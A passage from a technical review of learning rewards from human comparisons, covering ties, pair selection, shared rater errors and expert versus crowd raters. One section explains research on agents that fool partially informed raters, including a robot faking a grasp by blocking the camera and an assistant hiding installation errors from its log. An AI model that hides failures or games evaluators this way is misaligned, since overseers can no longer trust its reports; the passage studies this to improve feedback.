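Ties can also be useful training data. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the predicted rewards of two tied clips. With a scripted labeller that could declare ties, this raised average scores by about 27% across eight tasks. In a task where a small mass has to reach a target, the penalty raised PEBBLE's score from about 1 to 677, because fewer than 5% of pairs had a clear winner.

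A tie can mean that two clips are equally good or that the rater can't tell which is better, and only the first justifies making their predicted rewards more similar. Metcalf and colleagues let raters choose between separate answers for the two cases, while Kadokawa and colleagues recorded both as the same label.

### Finding pairs that people can tell apart

Several newer methods learn which comparisons people can make. CLARIFY places clips on a learned map, moving two clips apart if the rater could choose between them and closer together if the rater skipped the pair. It then favours new pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, and uses disagreement to choose among those. On the same four tasks, this raised the share of pairs that the script could judge to between 47% and 76%.

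The method's human test was small, with three runs of 100 labels each on a walking task. With the method, labels matched the benchmark 87% of the time, against 67% when pairs were chosen by disagreement alone, and the robot's return rose from 266 to 421. The authors did the labelling themselves, so they knew the task, and they followed instructions that closely mirrored the benchmark. Their 67% match suggests that close pairs can be hard to judge even for people who know what the designers want.

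Making questions as easy as possible is a mistake. When Mu and colleagues always chose the pairs most likely to be clear, success on the sweeping task fell from 68% to 49%. They think the questions became too similar, which is probably also why Metcalf and colleagues' high-agreement pairs did poorly.

Other methods change the clips themselves. In S-EPOA, the robot first learns a range of distinct skills without labels, and the program then compares clips from skills that seem to differ in reward. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs with visibly different motion. DAPPER trains a new policy from scratch after every ten questions and compares it with earlier policies. Starting from scratch can lead to a quite different gait, while an agent that only adjusts its old behaviour tends to produce similar clips.

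DAPPER also learns to predict which pairs people can distinguish, and gives that prediction more weight in the robot's reward than the learned preference. With a simulated rater who could see only large differences, it learned the target posture, while methods that compared clips from a single policy failed to do so within 2,000 questions. However, DAPPER needs much more computation, and it rewards the robot partly for behaving differently, not only for behaving well.

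None of these papers repeats the crowd study with its own method, so it isn't known whether clearer pairs would have closed the Walker's gap late in training. There is reason to doubt that they would, because an easy question is useful only while the robot can't predict the answer. Once the reward model ranks walking above falling, another such pair adds almost nothing, and the remaining uncertainty is about differences that people find hard to see. Bıyık and colleagues' rule is to stop when even the best remaining question would add too little information to justify asking it.

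Longer clips could make small differences visible. If one gait earns 0.1 more reward per clip and keeps gaining at that rate, the gap is 1 in clips ten times as long. At β = 1, a rater picks the better gait 73% of the time, so about a dozen votes are enough to show which is better, instead of 1,100. Even with the longer clips, that takes roughly a ninth of the viewing time. This assumes that people can judge a long clip as evenly as a short one. The reward model also still has to infer which of several hundred steps made the difference.

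## Errors that raters share and that more labels do not remove

More votes and longer clips help when raters can't tell which of two segments is better. They don't help when most raters confidently choose the worse one. Suppose a misleading clip leaves each rater with only a 20% chance of picking the better segment of a pair:

| Raters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10% |
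| 5 | 6% |
| 11 | 1% |

A majority vote favors the more common answer, so it improves accuracy only on pairs that each rater gets right more than half the time.

A reward model also learns errors that most raters share. If 80% of labels favour the worse segment, the loss at β = 1 is lowest when the model scores that segment ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 units, above the better one. The standard error of this estimate falls from 0.25 with 100 labels to 0.025 with 10,000, so extra labels make the estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

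Random flips weaken the signal but do not reverse it as long as the flip probability ε is below 0.5. On the misleading pair, ε is in effect 0.8, so the multiplier $1-2\varepsilon$ is −0.6 and the signal is reversed.

An overall mistake rate can hide errors that raters share. Suppose raters mislabel 80% of the time on the 5% of pairs that are misleading, and 5% of the time on the rest. The overall rate is about 9%, within the range that Ibarz and colleagues measured for their Atari contractors. If those mistakes were random, about one and a half times as many labels would make up for them. But training steers the agent towards behaviour with a high learned reward, so if raters overrate a rare kind of behaviour, it can become most of what the agent does.

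*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common model of how people score single actions, in which each score is the true reward plus a bias and random noise. More scores average out the noise but not the bias, so if the bias is large enough to put the wrong action on top, no amount of data can identify the best one.

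Comparisons remove a bias that raises every clip's rating equally, but not one that raises the ratings of only some clips. If clip A is one unit better than clip B, but everyone overrates B by 2.4 units, raters with β = 1 choose A only 20% of the time.

A bias that preserves the order of the actions does much less damage. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, raters in effect square the true reward, which exaggerates some differences, but the best action still ranks first. They assume that real raters' biases are all of this kind, because a biased person should still recognise the best action on average. An early experiment with a simulated robot hand showed that this assumption is optimistic.

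### When raters can't see what matters

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Everyone who watched the clip saw it from the same angle, so adding more raters would not have corrected the mistake. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

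Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed the general case in which raters see only part of what an agent does. In their model, the rater uses what is visible to form a belief about what really happened, and prefers the run with the higher expected return under that belief. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard training treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything.

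Let $J$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average return that raters would estimate from what they can see. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. If that policy isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of two faults when compared with the best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate its runs by more, and it looks better to them.
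- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate its runs by less, but its true return is lower because making a good impression has a cost.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Write $E^+$ for the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's runs and $E^-$ for the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

If a policy looks better to raters than the best one but is actually worse, $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger for it than for the best one, so raters either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on raters and doesn't require intent.

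In the paper's first example, an assistant installs graphics software on a user's computer. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can add a short command that suppresses error messages. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and skipping the installation 0. The table shows the average return of each choice, first in reality and then as raters would judge it. Trusting raters put the chance that an empty log hides a failure at 10%, and suspicious raters put it at 90%.

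| Assistant's choice | True return | Judged by trusting raters | Judged by suspicious raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Raters who trust an empty log teach the assistant to hide its errors, although hiding them is actually half a point worse than showing them. With these numbers, raters favor showing errors only if they think more than 83% of empty logs hide a failure.

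Suspicious raters can cause the other fault. In the second example, a successful installation shows no message by default, but the assistant can turn on a long, detailed log that users would rather not read. If raters assume that no message means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce the log every time.

The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater and that raters don't know which policy produced the run. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly could estimate its average return without watching anything, and the problem would disappear. Real raters can't do that, but telling them which tricks the agent has been using would presumably help. An experienced system administrator may already know to distrust an empty log, and this expertise would improve the labels even though the administrator sees no more than a novice does.

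These imaginary raters are otherwise better than real ones. They hold consistent beliefs and never press the wrong key, so the faults can occur without carelessness.

Lang and colleagues also tried correcting the formula to include what raters believe, using simulated raters in four versions of the two software examples. Standard training never produced the best behaviour, while training with the corrected formula did so in three of the four versions, though according to their theory one of those successes was luck.

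The failure occurred because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors. Comparisons can therefore determine only the average value of these two outcomes, so a reward function that assigns a huge reward to suppressing errors can fit the labels perfectly. The correction also requires knowing what each rater believes. Showing raters the full log for at least some runs seems more practical.

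### Judging decisions instead of points

Labels can also mislead even when every rater sees everything and chooses sensibly. The usual formula assumes that people compare clips by adding up the reward in each. If they compare clips on some other basis, their labels will all bias the reward model in the same way.

Knox and colleagues give an example on a grid, where the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. Suppose two clips start five steps from the goal. In one the agent takes two steps towards it, and in the other it takes two steps away.

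| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best return still possible at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best return still possible at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The two clips have the same summed reward, so a model based on summed reward predicts that raters will split evenly between them. A model based on regret, with β = 1, predicts that raters will pick the first clip 98% of the time, which is surely closer to what people would do.

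To fit those choices, a reward model that uses the summed-reward formula has to score the clips four points apart. It might assign a reward of 0 to each step towards the goal and −2 to each step away, although the true reward for both is −1. The mistake is useful here, as was the Atari raters' shaping of the reward in Enduro.

The two ways of judging can also rank clips in opposite orders. If an agent buys a lottery ticket and wins, the clip has a high summed reward even though buying the ticket was a bad decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the 2022 paper behind the regret model, suggests that people can judge either way and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up the idea of steering raters towards the model that the algorithm assumes.

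Judging by regret requires more of raters than adding up points, because they have to know at least roughly what the best move would have been. The 2022 paper notes that raters with little expertise are less likely to know this. For example, a chess clip might show a player giving up a queen to force checkmate five moves later. The player scores no points in the clip, so summed reward gives a tie. A strong player sees a brilliant decision, while most beginners see a lost queen. Adding more beginners would strengthen the wrong answer, and one strong player's judgment could be more useful than all of theirs.

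### What raters believe the agent can do

The regret model assumes that raters imagine a perfect agent taking over when the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters may instead imagine the agent they think they are training.

Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long detour. After a clip on the cliff road, a perfect driver can still earn 10 points. A driver with a 10% chance of a crash that costs 100 points can expect

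$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -1$$

If the clips themselves earned the same reward and either driver can still earn 6 points after the detour clip, a rater who trusts the car should prefer the cliff road and a rater who doesn't should prefer the detour. Both raters want the car to arrive safely, but they disagree about how well it drives.

In Dandekar and colleagues' model, the rater's belief about the agent's future behaviour replaces the perfect agent in the regret formula. The ideal belief is the one that leads to the best policy the agent can learn from the available pairs of clips, which isn't always the belief that the agent will be perfect. If the rater's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal one by at most δ, the loss in return is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, the same formula as Cheng and colleagues' limit on errors in value estimates. A wrong belief can make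 the agent choose an action that is up to δ worse, and the agent may repeat that choice at every step.

The proof covers single-step clips, labels without random errors, and an agent that can store a separate choice for every situation and follows every label. It doesn't show how large the loss would be for a neural network trained on a few hundred noisy comparisons.

To test the idea in a less restricted case, Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that cost 200. The agent took random actions at a fixed rate, and a simulated rater labelled clips according to the rate it assumed. These are the average returns after training:

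| Rate assumed by the rater | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the true rate was 0.1, assuming a perfect agent gave a better result.

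In this table, raters lost more points by distrusting a capable agent than by trusting a clumsy one, although the paper emphasises the danger of trusting a clumsy agent near a cliff. Raters who assumed a perfect agent lost only about 0.4 points when the true rate was 0.3 and 1.1 points when it was 0.5. Pessimistic raters lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points when the agent was perfect. A different grid could easily reverse this result.

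The human experiment tested whether beliefs about the agent affect people's labels. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online to help improve a simulated self-driving car and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video.

Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one car in each pair drove faster and left less room for error. After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the team had 46 participants in each group. It analysed only the answers given with extreme confidence and averaged them for each person.

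People who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, after correcting for multiple comparisons). A test across all three groups gave p = 0.033. The paper describes the effect as small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one picks a person at random from each video group, the one who saw the crash is more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video.

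This is reasonable evidence that a short video can shift many raters' answers in the same direction, but the analysis left out nearly half of the participants and all the less confident answers. The result also doesn't prove that beliefs about the car caused the shift, because watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general. Participants' written comments were more critical of the car after the crash video, which supports the paper's explanation but doesn't rule out the other one. The team didn't train a car on these labels, so it isn't known whether a difference of this size would affect the driving.

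Dandekar and colleagues suggest a remedy that takes little effort. Researchers can tell raters about the agent's known limits, or show them its current behaviour before each round of labelling. The second needs some care early in training, because raters who see a robot flail may assume it will always be clumsy, and the grid results suggest that such pessimism can be harmful.

### Choosing the better-looking clip

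Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, found another gap between what people prefer and what the benchmark rewards. Their method starts with a rough reward function and learns a correction from comparisons. In a test, five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each run used 400 comparisons, all from the first 200,000 steps of training.

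The interface displayed each clip's total benchmark reward above the animation to help undecided volunteers choose. In the paper's examples, most people still preferred the clip with the lower total. Cao and colleagues explain that a clip with a high total can look clumsy.

The benchmark's formula rewards keeping the robot's hand close to the handle and moving the window towards its open position, but it has no term for smooth movement. A jerky arm that stays near the handle can therefore outscore a smooth one that is still approaching it.

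The paper gives only selected examples, so it doesn't show how often people chose the lower-scoring clip. In those examples, volunteers chose it even though they could see which clip the benchmark favoured.

### Why filters miss patterned errors

In all of these cases, the chance of a wrong label depends on what is in the clips. Li and colleagues call this feature-dependent noise and study several forms of it in their 2026 work on simulated errors. They replace the fixed mistake rate ε with a function $N(\sigma^1, \sigma^2)$ that gives each pair its own chance of a flipped label. $N$ can be zero for most pairs and close to 1 for a few. The labels for those few are almost always wrong, even if the average mistake rate is only 10%.

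The study covers errors on pairs with similar movements, pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards, and pairs that look alike in a compressed description produced by a neural network. Other errors depend on torque, because a robot that applies very different forces at its joints can look unstable and confuse a rater. Hybrid versions combine nearly equal predicted rewards with similarity or torque. An adversarial version uses knowledge of the correct answers to place errors where RIME, Cheng and colleagues' filter for random flips, is least likely to catch them.

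With 30% of labels wrong, agents trained with RIME got these average returns:

| Where the errors fall | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar compressed descriptions | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Different torques | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Nearly equal predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Hybrid with movements | 369 | 295 | 156 |
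| Hybrid with descriptions | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Hybrid with torques | 338 | 403 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 408 | 85 |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, every kind of patterned error did more harm than random errors, but on Walker, six of the eight kinds did less harm. Each score averages only five runs, and the standard deviations are often above 100, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance. With 10% of labels wrong, patterned errors did more harm than random errors in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

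Hybrid errors produced the lowest score in 10 of the 12 combinations of robot and error rate. But Li and colleagues used different mixing weights for the torque hybrid in different conditions. If they picked the weights after seeing the results, the torque hybrid would look harder to handle than it is.

A filter for random flips can fail when raters share an error. If 80% of the labels on a certain kind of clip are wrong, the model learns the wrong answer for that kind. A wrong label then has a loss of 0.22 and a correct one has a loss of 1.61, so a filter that removes the labels with the highest loss would remove the correct ones first.

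Using several reward models to check each other, as in Huang and colleagues' TREND, probably wouldn't remove the errors that raters share, because the models are all trained on labels from the same raters, even though they start from different random weights.

Errors are sometimes easier to find when they follow a pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why RIME performed well despite the torque-based errors on Walker, since a model may be able to learn where mistakes are if they mostly affect clips with large torques. That can only work if enough correct labels remain to reveal the errors.

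The study also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which have no filter. SURF often did worst on HalfCheetah. It uses its own reward model to label extra pairs, so a mistake the model learned from raters can spread to pairs that nobody has judged. RUNE was usually the most stable.

RIME came first in 6% of the conditions on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time. RIME therefore did poorly on HalfCheetah, but its filter seems to have been useful on Walker and Quadruped.

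Formulas generated all of these errors, and nobody has measured how often non-expert raters make each kind. The closest to a natural test used Qwen 2.5-VL, a vision-language model, as the rater in a robot soccer task. The model's three sizes got 46%, 36% and 30% of the labels wrong, mostly on similar images, and no agent learned the task. Li and colleagues point out that the goal sometimes almost hid the ball, which a human rater could also miss.

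### Telling errors from legitimate preferences

So far, "wrong" has mostly meant different from the benchmark or a known correct answer. Outside a simulation there may be no such answer, and raters who all differ from the benchmark in the same way may want something else rather than be mistaken.

OpenAI trained a car in the game Enduro to keep level with traffic, as its trainer wanted, although the game rewards overtaking. The team also trained a robot to do a backflip in two ways, one using under an hour of human comparisons and the other using a reward function that took two hours to write by hand. Both robots managed the flip, but the team found the one trained on comparisons much more elegant. If the hand-written function had been the benchmark, some of the labels that produced the more elegant backflip would probably have counted as mistakes.

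Raters fooled by a fake grasp and raters who really prefer smooth movement would both give consistent labels, so neither checking agreement between raters nor filtering labels can distinguish a shared error from a real preference.

The most direct way to tell a shared error from a real preference is to give raters the missing information and ask again. For the robot hand, that would mean adding a second camera view. If raters then change their minds, their first answers were errors by their own standards; otherwise, the case for a real preference is much stronger. Cao and colleagues' volunteers partly passed this test, because they could already see the benchmark's totals. But they couldn't tell from a total what had earned the points, so showing them that one clip had moved the window further would be a better test.

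Such an experiment needs a control group that judges the same clips twice without new information. People who slip at random 10% of the time will change their answer on

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$$

of pairs for no reason at all. Only changes beyond that level can be due to the second camera.

Researchers can also vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the camera angle or the wording of an instruction whose meaning stays the same. A rater's preference about the robot's behaviour should stay the same when these details change. Beliefs about the agent are harder to test this way because true beliefs ought to influence the answer. For these, researchers can compare raters' expectations with how the trained agent performs.

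Showing raters the finished agent provides a third kind of evidence. Suppose the Pong contractors, whose liking for hits taught the agent to drop the ball, watched whole games and disliked the result. They could still have compared the clips sincerely and seen them accurately. The error would be treating their liking for hits as a complete description of good play. More labels on short clips would not correct that error, but asking the same people to compare whole games might.

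Even good evidence about what raters want may not settle whose wishes should count. Christiano and colleagues, for example, removed a torque penalty from their robot tasks. If raters could see the torque and still preferred the more forceful robot, their labels would no longer be errors of perception, but the owner who has to replace the motors might still want the gentler robot.

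## What changes when raters are experts or better informed

A comparison between expert and non-expert raters measures several advantages at once unless the researchers vary them separately, which hardly anyone has done. Experts usually know what the task's designer wants, because in most experiments they are the researchers who set the task. They also tend to have more practice at judging clips and a better idea of what to look for. The first advantage does not require expertise. If a robot's owner tells a rater to prefer gentle movements, the rater's labels will change, even though the rater has learned nothing about robotics.

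### One expert against seven non-experts

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran one of the few experiments in which an expert and a group of non-experts trained the same agents. They were mainly studying a different kind of label, where the rater calls a single clip good or bad instead of comparing two. They recruited 20 people unfamiliar with the simulated robots: seven to train a running robot called Cheetah, seven to train Swimmer, and six to teach a one-legged robot a backflip. Each person watched sample videos of good and bad behaviour, then spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order.

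In White and colleagues' study, one author also labelled Cheetah and Swimmer in both ways, as an expert. On both robots, and with both kinds of label, the expert's agents did better than the non-experts' agents on average. The paper plots the expert's scores but doesn't give them as numbers, and each expert curve is a single training run.

That is weak evidence. Even if the author were no better than the participants, a single run would beat the average about half the time, and all four would do so about one time in 16 if the runs were independent. The Cheetah average was also easier to beat because, with ratings, one non-expert's agent ended below −10, while the others all ended above zero and usually above 20. If six agents had scored 30 and the seventh −10, the average would be about 24, and each of the six would have beaten it. White and colleagues suspect that people whose agents did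 very badly hadn't understood the task. If so, a clearer explanation might have closed part of the gap.

The expert, an author, may also have had far more practice than the participants, who were doing the task for the first time. An author had labelled 21 other Cheetah runs to find the best number of rating levels, and this may have been the same person. The experiment also fixed the labelling time rather than the number of labels, so a rater who answers faster gives the reward model more data.

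The type of label mattered for both kinds of rater. Non-experts gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. On Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips were often very similar. Non-experts' agents did about as well with ratings as with comparisons, or better, and the expert's agents did better with ratings on both robots. Participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

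### Researchers who label their own data

Some teams avoid non-experts altogether. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) proposed a reward model built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The model considers everything that has happened so far in a clip and learns which moments matter most to the rater's choice. The authors supplied all the human labels themselves, between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task. They explain that control tasks need high-quality feedback from people who know the field, that training other labellers takes a lot of effort, and that crowdsourced labels can be noisy.

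This is a sensible way to test a reward model, but it provides little evidence about expertise. The authors knew robotics, knew what counted as success and wrote the instructions. They also knew what their reward model could learn from a clip, and they had a stake in its success. Since no non-experts labelled the same clips, nobody can tell whether the authors' labels were better than non-experts' would have been, or which of these factors made them better. The authors also judged the finished agents. They didn't know which agent they were watching, which rules out simple favouritism, but the same people decided what counted as good behaviour in both training and the final evaluation.

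The results show that experts also disagree with the benchmark. Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between their own labels and a scripted labeller's on every task. In one maze, the script rated an ant-like robot that was closer to the goal but lying on its back above one that was still on its feet. The author preferred the one on its feet. A large gap between human and scripted labels is therefore not a sign that the humans lack experience.

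The gap is also a poor indicator of how useful the labels are. The table gives average scores for agents trained on scripted labels and on the authors' labels. For the robot arm, the scores are success rates. For the other tasks, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert's.

| Tasks | Standard reward model, script | Standard reward model, authors | Transformer, script | Transformer, authors |
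|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 26 | 20 | 50 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | 80 | 62 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 77 | 73 | 78 | 75 |

With the standard reward model, the authors' labels did worse than the script's on all three groups of tasks, including by 17 points on walking and hopping. With the transformer, the same labels did slightly better than the script's on walking and hopping. If the labels had come from a crowd, readers might have blamed the 17-point gap on the raters rather than the reward model.

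### How rarely anyone tests non-experts

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models, purely theoretical papers and papers that existed only as preprints. Only 22 of the 45 had tested their method with people other than the authors. Nine of those 22 (41%) included non-experts, which is one in five of all the studies reviewed. The median number of participants was 19 among the 18 studies that reported it.

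The count isn't exact. It lists Cheng and colleagues' paper as having no outside participants, although five students taught its robot to do backflips, and it gives 50 users for Metcalf and colleagues' crowd study, which had 2,033 (50 people judged each pair). A few corrections wouldn't change the conclusion that most methods meant to learn from ordinary people have learned only from scripts, their inventors or other specialists.

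Muslimani and Taylor ran their own study with 16 people. Their method teaches the reward model in advance that random flailing deserves the lowest reward, so that raters don't have to spend labels on it. With human labels it beat PEBBLE on two balancing tasks. Twelve of the participants worked in AI or machine learning, one in another part of computer science and three in other fields. These are the final scores of agents trained with the new method:

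| Task | Computing background | No computing background | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 614 | 649 | 0.69 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 642 | 328 | 0.23 |

The study found no significant difference between participants with and without a computing background, and it describes this as encouraging for non-expert users. But only three participants came from outside computing, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference. On the pendulum task, the confidence intervals are consistent with those three being anywhere from about 160 points ahead of the others to about 790 points behind. The learning-speed figures for that task are almost identical when participants are grouped by education instead, so the participants without a computing background were probably the ones without a degree. The study can't separate the effects of the two.

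The instructions may have made background less important anyway. Muslimani and Taylor told participants that a pole whirling in full circles is usually worse than one that barely moves. A newcomer could easily think the opposite, since whirling looks like progress. An experienced person knows that the pole has to reach the top slowly enough to stay there, but one sentence was enough to give participants the conclusion.

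The newest of these studies, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), had even fewer outsiders. Seven of its eight raters came from computing or AI, three of them from reinforcement learning. They rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, of a hopping robot, or of both. They could choose their own rating scale, and they used from 4 to 12 levels. They often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same benchmark reward, so a shared professional background didn't make them rate alike.

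The team's method, R4, deals with this by using only the order of the levels. It takes one clip from each of a rater's $n$ levels, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\text{predicted rank}_i - \text{rated level}_i\right)^2$$

with both ranks and levels numbered from 0. A person who uses four levels and a person who uses twelve can both supply a valid order, and the program never has to guess what reward a "7" stands for. The method by White and colleagues instead gives each level a range of predicted reward, based on how often the rater used that level, and pulls all clips with the same rating towards the middle of the range.

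With 100 ratings per person, hopping agents trained with R4 averaged 1,410 points, compared with 724 for the older method on the same ratings. On the reaching task, agents trained on simulated ratings did only slightly better than those trained on human ones. So differences between raters that look serious in the raw data can do little harm if the algorithm doesn't depend on them. The study had no separate group of non-experts, so we can't tell from it whether their ratings would have worked as well.

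### Teaching a crowd what the researchers want

Yuan and colleagues instead focused on preparing non-experts. Their roughly 100 workers came from many professions and ranged in age from 18 to 45. Besides the explained examples and the filter from the left-turn test, the researchers gave workers standards for judging clips and improved the task description when they noticed a common mistake. In the left-turn test, the examples and the filter each raised workers' agreement with the researchers, which reached 98%.

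The examples gave the workers new information, while the filter excluded labels from workers who disagreed with the authors. Excluding those labels was bound to increase agreement with the authors, so it accounts for part of the final rise.

Suppose the filter has 20 check pairs and a pass mark of 16. A worker who guesses passes 0.6% of the time, and one who agrees with the authors on 90% of pairs passes 96% of the time. A careful worker who prefers a slightly different style of driving, and so agrees on 70% of pairs, passes only 24% of the time. Such a filter removes almost all workers who guess, but it also removes most careful workers who disagree with the authors this often. That is fine if the goal is to capture the authors' intention, but a problem if the goal is to find out what people want.

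Filtering can help a lot when the disagreements are random mistakes. Under the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule, a label with a 15% chance of being wrong is worth 49% of an error-free one, and a label with a 2% chance is worth 92%. A filter that cut the error rate from 15% to 2% would be a net benefit as long as it discarded less than about 47% of the labels.

Yuan and colleagues then trained agents on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot behaviour. The table gives average scores with Implicit Q-Learning, an algorithm that learns from recorded data. The first number in each pair is for a simple reward model and the second for a transformer.

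| Tasks | Benchmark reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, running and hopping | 82 | 74, 70 | 73, 69 |
| Mazes | 57 | 59, 58 | 56, 56 |
| Robot hand | 59 | 53, 55 | 49, 54 |

The crowd's labels were nearly as good as the script's. With another learning algorithm, TD3BC, the results varied much more. On the walking, running and hopping tasks, crowd labels scored 52 against the script's 75 with the simple reward model, but 72 against 63 with the transformer. As with the labels that Kim and colleagues made themselves, the same human labels could look poor or excellent depending on the software.

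For the Atari games, workers compared 2,000 pairs per game:

| Game | Game score as reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78 | 62 | 65 |
| Breakout | 80 | 3 | 34 |
| Enduro | 197 | 190 | 192 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |

Yuan and colleagues report that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences are smaller than the spread between the three training runs. Apart from Qbert, only Breakout shows a clear difference. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors did badly in Breakout because they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. That preference may have helped in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, because an agent that learns from recorded play is unlikely to discover the trick of dropping the ball.

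In the driving tasks, crowd-trained cars succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for script-trained cars and 70% for cars trained on a hand-written reward with eight terms. The advantage came mostly from the left turn, where crowd-trained cars succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for script-trained cars and 53% for those trained on the hand-written reward. Yuan and colleagues also found that the crowd-trained cars drove more cautiously and followed the rules better. The raters knew nothing about reinforcement learning, but most adults have years of experience with traffic, so calling these raters non-experts is a little misleading for this task.

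### Author labels and crowd labels on the same archives

Kim et al. and Yuan et al. used the same learning algorithm on eight of the same D4RL tasks, which allows a rough comparison between expert and crowd labels. The two teams' agents scored differently even with the benchmark reward, so the table gives each team's average score with human labels as a percentage of its average with that reward.

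| Tasks and reward model | Authors' labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| Four mazes, simple | 34% | 98% |
| Four mazes, transformer | 84% | 97% |
| Four walking and hopping tasks, simple | 74% | 90% |
| Four walking and hopping tasks, transformer | 99% | 75% |

The crowd does better in three of the four rows. The exception is largely due to one hopping archive, on which the crowd-trained transformer scored 23, compared with 97 for the benchmark reward.

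This doesn't mean that a crowd worker's label is worth more than a roboticist's, because the crowd probably labelled much more. Its datasets cover 15 million steps over 30 tasks, or about 500,000 steps per task, while the authors' comparisons covered between 20,000 and 200,000. The crowd results are also averages of only three runs, and differences between the two teams' software may have affected the results. The comparison does suggest that any advantage the authors had in skill was small enough for a well-instructed crowd to make up with more labels.

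A study that uses archived clips can't show whether the same is true late in training. In Metcalf and colleagues' study, the crowd-trained and script-trained agents began to differ only after labelling had stopped, while they were still producing new behaviour. An archive has no such stage, because all the clips exist before anyone labels them. The pairs also don't become harder to tell apart as the agent improves. If the reward model overrates behaviour that nobody recorded, it does little harm, because the agent rarely tries that behaviour.

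Recordings of skilled behaviour seem to avoid this problem, since raters have to compare one good clip with another. On recordings of an expert robot hand using a hammer, agents trained with crowd labels scored 91 with the simple reward model and 127 with the transformer, while those trained with scripted labels scored 127 with both. But an agent that mostly copies an expert can score well even if the reward adds very little. To test how well raters judge skilled behaviour, researchers would have to check the labels themselves or train an agent that is free to depart from the recordings.

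### Changing how raters compare clips

Even a rater who knows the goal exactly has to decide how to compare two clips. Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every move, gains one for each coin, and gets 50 for reaching its destination. In both clips, the van starts six moves from the destination and makes four moves. In the first, it picks up two coins and ends eight moves away. In the second, it heads straight for the destination and ends two moves away.

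| | Coins | Straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −4 |
| Best return still possible at the end | 42 | 48 |
| Total | 40 | 44 |

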